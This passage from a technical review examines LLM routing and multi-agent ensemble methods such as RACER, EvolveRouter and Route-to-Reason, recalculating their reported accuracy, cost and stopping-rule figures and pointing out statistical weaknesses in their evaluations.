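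Router scores can determine the number of models if a developer calibrates them on labelled questions. Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, take the scores of any router and ask every model above a certain threshold. To set the threshold, they count the labelled questions on which no selected model is right. They choose the threshold that selects the fewest models while satisfying

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

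where n is the number of labelled questions and ε is the miss rate that the user accepts. With 100 labelled questions and ε = 0.1, the threshold can allow at most nine misses. If new questions resemble the labelled ones, the expected miss rate on them is then at most 10%. An imaginary "null" model counts as right when all the real ones are wrong, which lets the system decline to answer.

Across four benchmarks and seven models, RACER was on average 3.6% more accurate than the routers it started from, and it used up to 58.6% fewer calls than asking every model. The guarantee covers the set of models but not the answer they vote for. A set with one right model and four wrong ones satisfies it, but a vote among the five could easily be wrong.

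### Stopping once answers agree

EvolveRouter decides how many agents to ask by looking at their answers. It calls agents in order of weight, starting with the highest. After k calls, it computes how much of the weight used so far belongs to the leading answer:

A(k) = total weight of the agents that gave the leading answer / total weight of the k agents called

The system stops calling agents once it has called a minimum number and A(k) has reached a set threshold, or once it has called a maximum number. It then combines their answers by weighted vote.

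Suppose that the first three agents have weights of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 and answer A, A and B:

| Agents called | Newest answer | Weight behind A | Weight used | Share held by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

With a minimum of two agents, the system returns A after the second call, whatever the threshold. With a minimum of three, it stops after the third call if the threshold is 0.7 but continues if the threshold is 0.8. In that case, a fourth agent with a weight of 0.07 that also answers A raises the share only to 0.29/0.37 ≈ 0.78. A fifth that answers A with a weight of 0.06 raises it to 0.35/0.43 ≈ 0.81, which exceeds the threshold.

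The rule needs a minimum number of agents because the share after one call is always 1. Without a minimum, the system would stop after the first agent on every question, which amounts to picking the agent with the highest weight. EvolveRouter called an average of 2.9 agents on 2Wiki and HotpotQA, so the minimum there must have been two. A minimum of one would give an average of exactly 1, and a minimum of three or more would give an average of at least 3.

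Two agreeing agents are not much evidence, but they give the same share as ten. Adaptive-Consistency, a rule that *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) builds on, takes the number of votes into account. It assumes at the start that every level of support for the leading answer is equally likely, then calculates the probability that this answer would keep its majority over the runner-up if sampling went on forever. The probability is 75% after one vote, 87.5% after two agreeing votes, 93.8% after three and 96.9% after four. A split of two to one gives 68.8%. A developer who wanted 95% would need four agreeing votes.

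Adaptive-Consistency assumes independent votes, but EvolveRouter's first two agents often share a backbone. Even separate models can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two related Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Requiring different backbones for the first two agents would make their agreement more informative, but not conclusive. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed on 6 of 46 graduate-level science questions. The wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude were also high-confidence, though this part of the study rests on very few questions.

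Whether a system stopped early can help indicate whether its answer is right. Medina (2026), in *Adaptive Consensus in LLM Ensembles via Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, tested a method that stops early if the models reach a consensus and otherwise falls back on the most frequent answer. On 546 graduate-level science questions, the early answers were right 81.1% of the time and the fallback answers 41.5%. An EvolveRouter user could flag every question on which the system reached the maximum number of agents without enough agreement.

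### What each change gained

Huang and colleagues tested EvolveRouter on AgentRouter's four datasets and on NGQA, which asks whether a food suits a person's health profile. They again used 100 test questions per dataset and three runs. Each cell gives F1, then EM:

| Method | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA | NGQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 75.2 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 56.2 | 62.8 / 37.1 | 60.3 / 50.1 | 48.4 / 4.0 |
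| RouteLLM | 71.5 / 65.0 | 68.3 / 55.3 | 59.9 / 38.0 | 62.5 / 51.3 | 47.2 / 4.0 |
| Small neural network | 72.6 / 64.0 | 68.9 / 56.3 | 60.9 / 37.0 | 48.3 / 39.3 | 48.8 / 4.3 |
| GraphRouter | 62.0 / 53.0 | 60.9 / 48.3 | 62.7 / 42.3 | 51.0 / 41.7 | 46.9 / 4.2 |
| AgentRouter, re-run | 75.5 / 67.7 | 69.4 / 56.3 | 63.0 / 41.3 | 62.8 / 51.3 | 50.0 / 8.7 |
| EvolveRouter | 77.7 / 70.3 | 72.3 / 60.3 | 64.7 / 41.7 | 69.8 / 60.0 | 54.0 / 9.7 |
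| Oracle | 91.8 / 86.0 | 87.8 / 79.7 | 80.5 / 60.7 | 72.8 / 60.7 | 69.3 / 27.0 |

EvolveRouter has the highest F1 of any real method on every dataset. Its lead over AgentRouter is largest on TriviaQA, at 7.08 points, and ranges from 1.7 to 4.1 elsewhere. The average lead is 3.6 points. If the paired standard error on each dataset is about 3 points, that average is 2.7 of its own standard errors above zero, which is fairly good evidence of a real improvement. Huang and colleagues also claim that EvolveRouter has the highest EM on every dataset, but GraphRouter's is slightly higher on NewsQA.

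On TriviaQA, EvolveRouter's EM is only 0.7 points below the oracle's. If Huang and colleagues measured the oracle before rewriting the prompts, EvolveRouter could in principle have scored higher than the oracle, because the agents give new answers with the rewritten prompts.

Each change can also work alone. The next table gives the F1 of the router with neither change, with one and with both, and the average number of agents that the stopping rule consulted:

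| Dataset | Neither | Stopping rule only | New prompts only | Both | Agents asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 75.5 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 2.9 |
| HotpotQA | 69.4 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 2.9 |
| NewsQA | 63.0 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 4.2 |
| TriviaQA | 62.8 | 63.1 | 68.5 | 69.8 | 7.4 |
| NGQA | 50.0 | 50.3 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 3.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the prompts. On average, the new prompts alone add 2.8 points of F1, and the stopping rule alone adds 0.7. The rule's effect is slightly larger than the prompts' on 2Wiki, although Huang and colleagues write that it is smaller on every dataset. It is also larger on GLEN-Bench, a second nutrition benchmark whose graphs include food prices and household income. There the stopping rule alone raised F1 from 49.4 to 53.5, while the new prompts alone raised it to 52.3.

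Because better prompts bring most of the gain, the comparison lacks an important baseline, the best single agent with a rewritten prompt. The "best agent" in the table appears to have its original prompt. Huang and colleagues conclude from EvolveRouter's lead over this agent that combining agents still helps after the prompts improve, but the lead could come partly or entirely from the prompts.

Surprisingly, stopping early raised F1. *Optimized Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (2026), which studies systems that vote yes or no, explains that stopping early would normally increase errors. The increase can be no larger than the share of questions on which the early vote and the full vote differ. EvolveRouter calls the agents with the highest weights first, so stopping early leaves out those with the lowest, whose small weights can add up to a wrong answer in a full vote.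 Even so, the stopping rule alone beat the best fixed number of agents (3, 5 or 10) by only 0.5 to 1.0 points, well within chance for 100 questions.

The reduction in agent use is more convincing. The rule cut the number of agents per question from 24 to between 2.9 and 7.4, a reduction of 69% to 88%, with no loss of F1. TriviaQA needed the most agents because its top-ranked agents disagreed more often. Differences in wording may add to the disagreement if the rule compares answers as strings.

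These figures count agents rather than model calls. Most agents make one to three calls each, so 2.9 agents make between 3 and about 9 calls and 7.4 agents make up to about 22, in addition to the calls that build the graph. Users may also wait longer, because the system needs each answer before it can decide whether to call another agent. A developer could shorten the wait by calling the first two agents at the same time, since the rule always needs at least two.

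### AgentRouter measured a second time

To compare the two systems, Huang and colleagues ran AgentRouter again. Its scores changed little on three of the four original datasets, but not on NewsQA:

| Dataset | Original F1 / EM | Re-run F1 / EM | Original F1 lead over best agent | Re-run lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 74.9 / 67.3 | 75.5 / 67.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | 70.5 / 57.3 | 69.4 / 56.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
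| NewsQA | 65.6 / 48.7 | 63.0 / 41.3 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA | 63.4 / 51.0 | 62.8 / 51.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The average lead over the best single agent fell from 2.1 points to 0.9. On NewsQA, F1 fell from 65.61 to 63.02 and EM from 48.67 to 41.33. Harder test questions probably didn't cause the drop, because the average agent had the same scores both times (58.0 F1 and 36.1 EM). GraphRouter's EM on NewsQA fell by a similar amount, from 50.7 to 42.3, so the training or the graphs may have changed for both routers.

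In the original experiments, AgentRouter's EM on NewsQA was far above that of any single agent. In the re-run, one of the Qwen2.5-7B agents beat both AgentRouter and EvolveRouter on EM. A vote of three agents had the best F1 on NewsQA in the original experiments, at 68.2, but scored 60.9 in the re-run, below the full vote. The standard deviation of AgentRouter's EM over three runs was 0.58 points in the re-run, so the spread between runs is a poor guide to how much a score can change when a team sets up the experiment again.

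The new table of individual EM scores resolves most of the odd decimals in the old one. Of its 120 scores, 112 end in .00, .33 or .67, as averages over three runs of 100 questions should. The other eight are the scores of the best agent and the best raw agent on the four original datasets. The main results use these eight scores, so the EM leads over the best single agent remain doubtful.

Simple routers come close to AgentRouter on some datasets. Huang and colleagues' version of RouteLLM, which compares an embedding of the question with a learned vector for each agent, has the same EM as AgentRouter on TriviaQA and an F1 only 0.2 points lower. A small neural network that takes only the question's embedding as input also matches AgentRouter's EM on HotpotQA, with an F1 0.4 points lower. Neither router needs a graph of the passages. However, the neural network is more than 14 points behind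 AgentRouter on TriviaQA, and RouteLLM is 4 points behind on 2Wiki. AgentRouter's graph may therefore be more useful for getting consistent results across datasets than for its lead on any one of them.

The new transfer tests are also less favourable. A router that Huang and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, with the original prompts in the pool, scored an F1 of 56.3 on 2Wiki, against 67.7 for majority vote. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a router trained on 2Wiki and tested on HotpotQA lost at most 2%. If routers for both datasets had learned to favour gpt-oss-20b, they should transfer well in both directions, so the HotpotQA router must have given a lot of weight to other backbones. On NewsQA it scored 55.1, below the average agent. Adding the prompts that the system had rewritten for HotpotQA raised this to 59.9, so some of the improved instructions helped on NewsQA even though the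 router's weights transferred poorly.

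## Route-to-Reason: picking one model and one strategy

AgentRouter and EvolveRouter ask several agents and combine their answers. It is cheaper to choose one agent in advance and call only that one. *Route to Reason* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a router that predicts how likely each agent in its pool is to answer correctly and how long its answer will be. The router then calls the agent with the best balance between the two. It uses length to estimate cost because providers usually charge by the token (a word or part of a word).

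Route-to-Reason pairs each of six backbone models with each of four strategies, giving 24 agents. Three of the backbones are ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The others, DeepSeek-R1-7B, DeepSeek-R1-14B and QwQ-32B, are "thinking" models, trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The abstract mentions seven models, and the seventh is presumably Qwen3-4B, which appears only in a separate experiment.

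All four strategies take a single call. Raw and chain-of-thought are much the same as in AgentRouter's pool. Under chain-of-draft, an agent also reasons in steps but may use at most five words for each. Under program-aided language (PAL), it writes Python code that computes the answer.

### Two predictions for every agent

A text encoder turns the question into a list of 768 numbers. Each backbone and each strategy has an embedding in two parts. The first part encodes a short description written by a language model and stays fixed. QwQ's description, for example, includes its strength in complex logic and its tendency to be verbose. The second part starts as random numbers, and training adjusts it so it can reflect how the backbone or strategy performs. Pan and colleagues found that the two parts together predicted correctness better than either did alone.

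The router joins the representations of question i, backbone j and strategy k into one list, z = [question; backbone; strategy], and passes it to two separate small neural networks, one for each prediction. Because an agent's representation combines those of its backbone and strategy, training on QwQ with one strategy also affects the predictions for QwQ with the other three.

The first network predicts â, the chance of a correct answer. Its training label y is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the loss is

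L = −y · log(â) − (1 − y) · log(1 − â)

If the agent is wrong, the loss is higher for a more confident prediction: 0.8 for a prediction of 0.55 and 3.0 for a prediction of 0.95. On questions that it can't tell apart, the network should predict the agent's average accuracy, as AgentRouter's does, so it predicts 0.30 if the agent is right on 30% of them.

The second network predicts the number of tokens, l̂, and its loss is the squared error (l̂ − l)². Squaring gives long answers a lot of influence, since an error of 5,000 tokens counts 2,500 times as much as an error of 100. The predictions were within 200 tokens about 80% of the time for the ordinary models and within 600 tokens about 60% of the time for the thinking models.

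### Trading accuracy against length

The router calls the agent with the highest score:

score = λ · â − (1 − λ) · l̂

A developer sets λ between 0 and 1, and a higher value is meant to favour accuracy. The formula subtracts a number of tokens, often in the thousands, from a probability that can't exceed 1, so the result depends heavily on how the router scales length. Pan and colleagues give no scaling rule, but they publish the predictions and scores for three questions. All of these scores fit

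score = â − 0.000025 · l̂

to three decimal places. This is what the original formula gives for unscaled tokens and a λ of about 0.999975. Every 1,000 tokens then cost as much as 2.5 percentage points of predicted accuracy.

One of the three questions is an olympiad problem about the largest possible size of a set of numbers. The table shows three of the agents, with scores for a λ of 0.9 and for the value that fits the published scores:

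| Agent | Predicted chance | Predicted tokens | Score, λ = 0.9 | Score, λ = 0.999975 | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, chain-of-draft | 0.556 | 9,757 | −975.2 | 0.312 | right |
| QwQ-32B, chain-of-thought | 0.569 | 11,624 | −1,161.9 | 0.278 | right |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chain-of-thought | 0.322 | 898 | −89.5 | 0.300 | wrong |

With unscaled token counts, a router with a λ of 0.9 would nearly always choose the shortest answer, even though that value looks like a strong preference for accuracy. Going from certain failure to certain success adds 0.9 to the score, and nine extra tokens cancel that gain. Developers would find a price per 1,000 tokens easier to set than λ.

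At the published setting, the router chose QwQ with chain-of-draft, which answered correctly in 9,157 tokens. With a slightly higher penalty of 2.7 points per 1,000 tokens instead of 2.5, the router would have chosen Qwen2.5-14B, which answered incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1-14B with chain-of-draft also answered correctly, in only 3,422 tokens, but the router had predicted 10,674 tokens and a 39% chance of success.

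### Predicted chances and weights

Route-to-Reason predicts each agent's chance of success separately, so its predictions can all be high or all be low, whereas AgentRouter's weights add up to 1 even when every agent is likely to fail. For the olympiad problem, the highest predicted chance was 0.569, and 13 of the 17 listed agents were below 0.35. For an easy word problem about two cousins' ages, all 13 listed agents were above 0.9.

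Softmax weights lose this information. At AgentRouter's softmax temperature of 0.25, three agents with predicted chances of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 would get weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. Three agents at 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 would get the same weights, because the gaps between them are the same. A developer with the predicted chances could decline the question with the lower chances or pass it to a stronger model. The developer could also use the chances to compute the log-odds weights for a vote, but Pan and colleagues always call one agent.

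A predicted chance can also be compared with what happened. If the predictions for a question are accurate, their sum should be close to the number of agents that answer correctly, at least on average over many questions. The published examples allow a rough check:

| Question | Agents listed | Sum of predicted chances | Agents that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem (GSM8K) | 13 | 12.5 | 8 |
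| Fractions (MATH) | 11 | 10.7 | 10 |
| Olympiad problem | 17 | 5.5 | 4 |

The predictions were too high each time, but three questions are weak evidence, particularly since Pan and colleagues chose them as illustrations and agents tend to succeed or fail together on the same question. A proper test would take every prediction near 0.95 in the test set and count how many of those answers were right. Pan and colleagues have the data for this but report only how often the predictor was correct, which doesn't show whether its probabilities are too high.

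### What the experiment found

Pan and colleagues took 600 questions each from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, plus 300 from OlympiadBench. They trained the router on 70% of the 2,100 questions and tested it on the other 30%, about 630. They also tested it on 300 questions from each of three datasets not used in training: SciQ (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and ARC-Challenge (harder school science).

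Route-to-Reason compares its router with four simpler ones. Random picks an agent at random. KNN finds the ten most similar training questions and picks the agent that did best on them, after penalizing length. RouteLLM chooses between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-7B. EmbedLLM predicts which agent is most likely to be right and ignores length.

| Method | Accuracy, training datasets | Tokens | Accuracy, unseen datasets | Tokens |
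|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.0% | 372 | 68.9% | 196 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.0% | 2,745 | 93.7% | 1,387 |
| Random | 69.5% | 1,272 | 79.0% | 498 |
| KNN | 76.9% | 1,101 | 88.6% | 419 |
| RouteLLM | 77.3% | 1,814 | 92.3% | 787 |
| EmbedLLM | 81.9% | 1,808 | 93.2% | 1,155 |
| Route-to-Reason | 82.5% | 1,091 | 94.2% | 394 |

Route-to-Reason was 2.5 points more accurate than QwQ, the best single model, and used 60% fewer tokens. It probably reduced computation by more than 60%, because QwQ is the largest model in the pool and uses the most computation per token. The score counts every model's tokens equally, which is one of several weaknesses of this kind of scoring.

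The router's accuracy gain over QwQ comes almost entirely from MMLU, where the router scored 82.5% and QwQ 71.8%. QwQ was about three points better on both MATH and OlympiadBench. If the router and QwQ disagree on 15% of the test questions, the paired standard error is about 1.5 points, so the router's overall lead of 2.5 points is suggestive but could be chance. Its lead over EmbedLLM is only about four questions. Its clearer advantage over EmbedLLM is that it used 40% fewer tokens, but Pan and colleagues did not test EmbedLLM with a length penalty, which might have closed much of that gap.

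When Pan and colleagues limited the router to QwQ and let it choose only the strategy, it was slightly more accurate than with the full pool of models. The other five models therefore reduced the cost but did not raise the accuracy, which makes the full router's accuracy lead less important.

The test results may also be too favourable. Pan and colleagues had no separate validation set and stopped training according to the loss on the test questions, so the router they report is one that suits those questions. The effect is probably small, because a network changes little from one pass over the data to the next, but it could matter for the small lead over EmbedLLM. KNN and RouteLLM may have benefited similarly, since Pan and colleagues tried several settings for each and reported the best.

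The unseen datasets are better evidence, because they had no influence on when training stopped. On them, Route-to-Reason roughly matched the accuracy of QwQ, the largest model, while using 72% fewer tokens. Its lead was 0.5 points, which is four or five questions out of 900.

The same method can decide when a model should think. Qwen3-4B scored 73.4% with 592 tokens when its thinking mode was off, and 82.4% with 3,113 tokens when it was on. When the router chose the mode for each question, the model scored 83.8% with 1,321 tokens.

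*RouteGoT* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) re-ran Route-to-Reason to compare it with its own system, which breaks a question into a graph of smaller tasks and routes each one. Every router had the same three options: a small Qwen3 model that answers directly, a medium one that uses chain-of-thought, and a large one that splits the task further. Over seven benchmarks, Route-to-Reason averaged 52.5%, compared with 51.0% for KNN, 53.0% for RouteLLM and 62.3% for RouteGoT, so its lead over the simpler routers had largely disappeared. However, a rival team had adapted Route-to-Reason for this test, and it had only three options to choose from rather than 24.

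Liu and colleagues also found that length is hard to predict. The average error was between 511 and 607 tokens for Route-to-Reason, KNN and RouteGoT. With a penalty of 2.5 points per 1,000 tokens, an error of 600 tokens changes an agent's score by 0.015, which changes the choice only when two agents are nearly tied. Errors of several thousand tokens, like the one on the olympiad problem, can change the choice much more often.

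### Choosing a model and a role at every step

Route-to-Reason makes one decision, before any model has answered. Two systems from 2026 instead make a new decision after each call, based on the results of earlier calls.

*GraphPlanner* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the router choose both a backbone model and one of three roles at each step. A planner splits the question into smaller ones, an executor answers the current one, and a summariser condenses the answers so far. The router uses a graph to represent past questions, responses and agents, along with the steps taken on the current question. Feng and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries sequences of choices and receives a reward. Each call's cost is subtracted from the reward, but the quality of the result is added only at the end, so the router must learn which early choices helped without immediate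 feedback on quality.

GraphPlanner averaged 63.6% over five groups of tasks, including mathematics, code and general knowledge, compared with 54.3% for RouterDC, the best single-call router. GraphPlanner made 8.1 calls per question and cost more than four times as much (605.0 against 138.7, in units that combine token counts and prices). On three datasets absent from training, GraphPlanner averaged 78% and RouterDC 58%. The comparison doesn't include a strong single model called eight times per question, for example with self-consistency, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing well and how much from making more calls.

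*Learning What to Retain* (Rajib, Zheng and Lou, 2026) addresses the overhead of passing every earlier step to the next agent. Its router picks one of 26 roles and one of five backbones at each step. One learned gate determines whether a new step is relevant and different enough to store, and another selects which stored steps to pass to the next agent. Another component determines when to stop, with a limit of six steps.

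This system averaged 77.7% on five benchmarks, against 75.3% for the strongest competitor, Puppeteer. Puppeteer also chooses agents step by step, but it ran every agent on the largest backbone, Qwen2.5-32B. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, this system cost 31.9% less than Puppeteer. A single call to Qwen2.5-32B averaged 73.9%, or 75.0% with a prompt that encourages longer reasoning.

Rajib and colleagues then replaced each component in turn with a simple default. Choosing backbones at random lowered accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, from 70.6% to 56.5%, while choosing roles at random lowered it only to 68.4%. Similarly, the backbone mattered far more than the strategy in AgentRouter's pool. But choosing backbones at random often selects the weak 3B and 12B models, so the drop to 56.5% exaggerates what the router adds over always using the best backbone.

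The benefit of the memory gates is less certain. A version of the system that passed on the full history scored 70.3% on GSM-Hard and 89.1% on HumanEval, almost the same as the gated system's 70.6% and 89.8%, but at a much higher cost. When Rajib and colleagues disabled both gates in the other test, the scores were 68.0% and 83.6%. Both versions store every step and show them all to the next agent, yet their scores differ by up to 5.5 points, which suggests that the results vary considerably with the set-up. The evidence that the gates reduce cost is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy.

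### Writing new strategies as code

All the routers so far choose from strategies that people designed. *Strategist* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) uses GPT-6 to write new ones as Python programs. Each program specifies which models to call, in what order, and what to do with the results. The programs can call three small Qwen3 models, each with thinking on or off. In each of ten rounds, GPT-6 searches a library of earlier programs, writes five candidates, runs them on sample questions, and stores them with their measured accuracy and cost. Later tasks can reuse the stored programs, and the library grew to 1,865.

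Strategist usually finds one strategy for a whole task, whereas a router chooses for each question. That strategy is a program that can still treat questions differently. For example, a program for recommending products starts a debate between models only for users whose preferences seem to be changing.

Lu and colleagues compared Strategist's results on 30 benchmarks with those of the best of 108 combinations of an existing strategy and a model setting. They chose that baseline using training questions, without the benefit of hindsight. Strategist averaged 74.7% accuracy and the baseline 74.0%, and Strategist's cost was 39% lower. On 24 benchmarks, Strategist clearly improved accuracy or cost without clearly worsening the other. Without further search, its strategies did the same on 7 of 10 benchmarks with GPT-5 models and on 8 of 10 with Gemini 2.5 models.

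The experiment also shows how much selecting a strategy by its score can inflate that score. Lu and colleagues picked each final strategy by its score on a separate set of questions, where the winners beat the baseline by 4.3 points on average. On the test questions, which they didn't use for selection, the lead was 0.7 points. Picking the best of up to 50 quite different programs inflates a score more than picking the best point to stop training a network, so Route-to-Reason's results are probably inflated much less.

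### Running many routers on the same answers

Each of these systems comes with its own models, questions and competitors, so their scores can't be compared directly. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-source library to solve this problem. The library sends every question to each of 18 open-weight models, with 7 to 671 billion parameters, and records the quality and cost of every response. Researchers can then train more than 16 routers on the same records and compare them on the same test. To add a router, a researcher only has to write its method for choosing and its loss. The library also varies how much cost counts in the score. Its standard candidates are models, not combinations of a model and a strategy.

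On the library's benchmark, which also includes long conversations, images and time series, GraphRouter had the highest average, 45.5, when only quality counted. A support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, had 45.1, and always using the largest model gave 38.7. No router was best on every kind of task. RouterDC was first on general language tasks when only quality counted, but tenth of eleven when cost mattered most. The comparison includes only the smallest and largest of the 18 models as fixed choices, so the routers' lead over the best single model is unknown and could be much smaller than their lead over the largest.

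The library also shows how much a router's score depends on the experimental setup. In the GraphPlanner experiments, Router-R1, which can call several models in turn, averaged 51.8%, about the same as GraphRouter's 51.9%. In the LLMRouter experiments, it scored 35.6 on general language tasks, while GraphRouter scored 80.5. The two teams share several members and used many of the same datasets. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak results of multi-step routers partly to the 3B model that splits the questions and merges the answers. The LLMRouter comparison did not include GraphPlanner.

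## Choosing only the strategy, with the model held fixed

In AgentRouter's pool, the choice of backbone explained at least about nine tenths of the spread in average scores, and the choice of strategy only a few per cent. A developer who has settled on one model may still gain by choosing a strategy separately for each question. Two experiments from 2026 tested this. *Select-then-Solve* (Zhou et al., ICML 2026) covers six strategies and four models. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested two small models to see when a debate is worth more than a simple vote.

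### Six strategies on ten benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-30B on 761 questions from ten benchmarks, once with each of six strategies, for a total of about 18,000 runs. Direct answering and chain-of-thought use one model call and no tools. ReAct, reflection, plan-execute and ReCode can search the web and run Python code. Plan-execute writes a plan and then carries it out, and ReCode solves the problem by writing a program and filling in its unfinished parts.

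The table gives GPT-5's accuracy (in %) on six of the benchmarks. GAIA contains questions that need web research, and SEAL contains questions about recent events.

| Benchmark | Direct | Chain-of-thought | ReAct | Plan-execute | Reflection | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 28 | 40 | 72 | 68 | 58 | 38 |
| SEAL | 16 | 34 | 28 | 48 | 46 | 10 |
| HotpotQA | 62 | 58 | 70 | 69 | 67 | 61 |
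| MMLU | 88 | 89 | 89 | 83 | 85 | 84 |
| MATH500 | 86 | 84 | 80 | 75 | 69 | 86 |
| HumanEval | 85 | 70 | 86 | 35 | 85 | 95 |

ReAct beats direct answering by 44 points on GAIA, or 22 of 50 questions, which is far more than chance would produce. Chain-of-thought scores 15 points below direct answering on HumanEval. On MMLU and MATH500, no strategy beats direct answering by more than a point, and reflection uses 9.4 times as many tokens on average.

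### Tools, prompts and answer formats

Only the comparison between direct answering and chain-of-thought isolates the effect of the prompt, because both use one call without tools. On GAIA, GPT-5 gains 12 points with chain-of-thought instead of direct answering. It gains another 32 with ReAct, which adds both tools and a loop of reasoning and action. Zhou and colleagues did not test ReAct without tools or direct answering with them, so their results don't show how much of the 32 points comes from the tools and how much from the loop.

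Access to tools does not guarantee a correct answer. The four strategies with the same tools score between 38% and 72% on GAIA. One SEAL question asks for the second-largest rice producer of 2023, which was China. Reflection made ten tool calls and still answered "India", as GPT-5 did without tools. ReAct answered correctly after five calls.

Prompts and tools also differ in which models they help most. On HumanEval, asking for step-by-step reasoning raises the score of Qwen3-30B, the weakest model, by 46 points and lowers GPT-5's score by 15. On GAIA, switching from direct answering to ReAct adds 16 points for Qwen3-30B and 44 for GPT-5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning structure mainly compensates for what a model cannot do alone. This fits the HumanEval scores, but on GAIA the strongest model, GPT-5, gained the most.

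Some of the scores probably reflect formatting errors rather than reasoning. Qwen3-Max scores 10% on MMLU with reflection, although guessing among four options would give 25%. Gemini solves 82% of the MATH500 problems directly and 12% with ReAct. Qwen3-30B solves 18% of the HumanEval tasks directly and 96% with ReCode, one point more than GPT-5. Every prompt asks for the final answer inside a LaTeX box, and the scoring program may often have failed to find it, particularly when the answer was a block of code. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that grades from a language model judge differed from exact matching by 13 points on MMLU.

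### Four averages for direct answering

The published averages for direct answering don't agree, because the tables weight the questions differently and use different sets of them. The third column below can be calculated from the published scores and the size of each benchmark:

| Model | Each benchmark counts equally | Each of the 761 questions counts equally | Figure in the oracle analysis | 229 held-out questions |
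|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 48.0 | 55.2 | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 41.3 | 47.8 | 41.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 21.9 | 26.1 | 21.9 | 24.9 |
| Average | 40.7 | 47.0 | 42.9 | 47.6 |

Four of the hardest benchmarks have only about 50 questions each. They contain 26% of the questions but get 40% of the weight when every benchmark counts equally, which lowers the average by about six points. The oracle analysis mixes two of these methods. Its figure for GPT-5 comes from the held-out questions, and its other three figures come from the average over benchmarks.

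The mixture of questions affects comparisons between strategies. In the oracle analysis, Gemini's best fixed strategy, chain-of-thought, scores 56.1% and direct answering scores 48.0%, a difference of 8.1 points. If every question counts equally for both strategies, the difference is 0.9 points.

The oracle gap is more reliable, because every question counts equally in all its figures. It is 24.1 points for Qwen3-30B, 21.6 for Qwen3-Max, 19.1 for Gemini and 12.4 for GPT-5. These average 19.3 points, so the 17.1 in Zhou and colleagues' abstract appears to be an error.

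### A router for strategies

The router of Zhou and colleagues is much simpler than AgentRouter's. An embedding model turns the question into 1,536 numbers, and a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, uses them to pick one of the six strategies. Each training question has one label, the cheapest strategy that answered it correctly. Questions that defeated every strategy are left out of training. The team trained one router per model on 532 questions and tested it on the other 229 (accuracy in %):

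| Method | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 60.3 | 55.5 | 49.8 | 24.9 | 47.6 |
| Best fixed strategy | 62.4 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 32.8 | 50.3 |
| Model's own choice | 60.3 | 56.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 46.7 |
| Router | 64.2 | 61.0 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Oracle | 72.9 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 56.8 | 68.9 |

The router beats the best fixed strategy by 2.8 points on average. It answers about 4 more questions correctly with GPT-5, 13 more with Gemini, 9 more with Qwen3-Max and no more with Qwen3-30B. If the router and the fixed strategy disagree on a quarter of the questions, the standard error of the lead is 3.3 points for one model and at least 1.7 for the average of four, so the lead is only suggestive. All five versions of the router had a higher average than the best fixed strategy, which is some reassurance.

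The version that reached 53.1% used 22 handcrafted features in addition to the embedding. One of them was the name of the benchmark, which isn't available for users' questions. The embedding alone reached 52.9%, so the extra features made little difference. For GPT-5, routing used about 7,000 tokens per question, compared with 14,000 for always using ReAct and 3,500 for always answering directly.

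Zhou and colleagues write that the router recovers up to 37% of the oracle gap. That figure is for Gemini's best version of the router, with the gap measured from direct answering. Measured from the best fixed strategy, the router recovers 2.8 of 18.6 points, or 15%.

A much cruder method might do better. Using the best strategy for each benchmark on all of that benchmark's questions would average 58.3% over the four models on the full set of 761 questions, compared with about 50% for the best single strategy. The 58.3% benefits from hindsight, because the same scores are used to choose the strategies and to test them, but the eight-point lead is large.

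The labels may explain why the router falls short of this. On HotpotQA, GPT-5 answers 62 of 100 questions correctly without tools and 70 with ReAct. When direct answering is correct, it is nearly always the cheapest correct strategy, so most of those 62 questions are labeled "direct", including the many that ReAct also answered correctly. A router that can't tell one HotpotQA question from another would then learn to answer directly and score eight points lower than ReAct. The logistic regression partly counteracts this by giving rare labels more weight. AgentRouter's soft target avoids the problem by giving every correct strategy the same share.

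### Models that pick their own strategy

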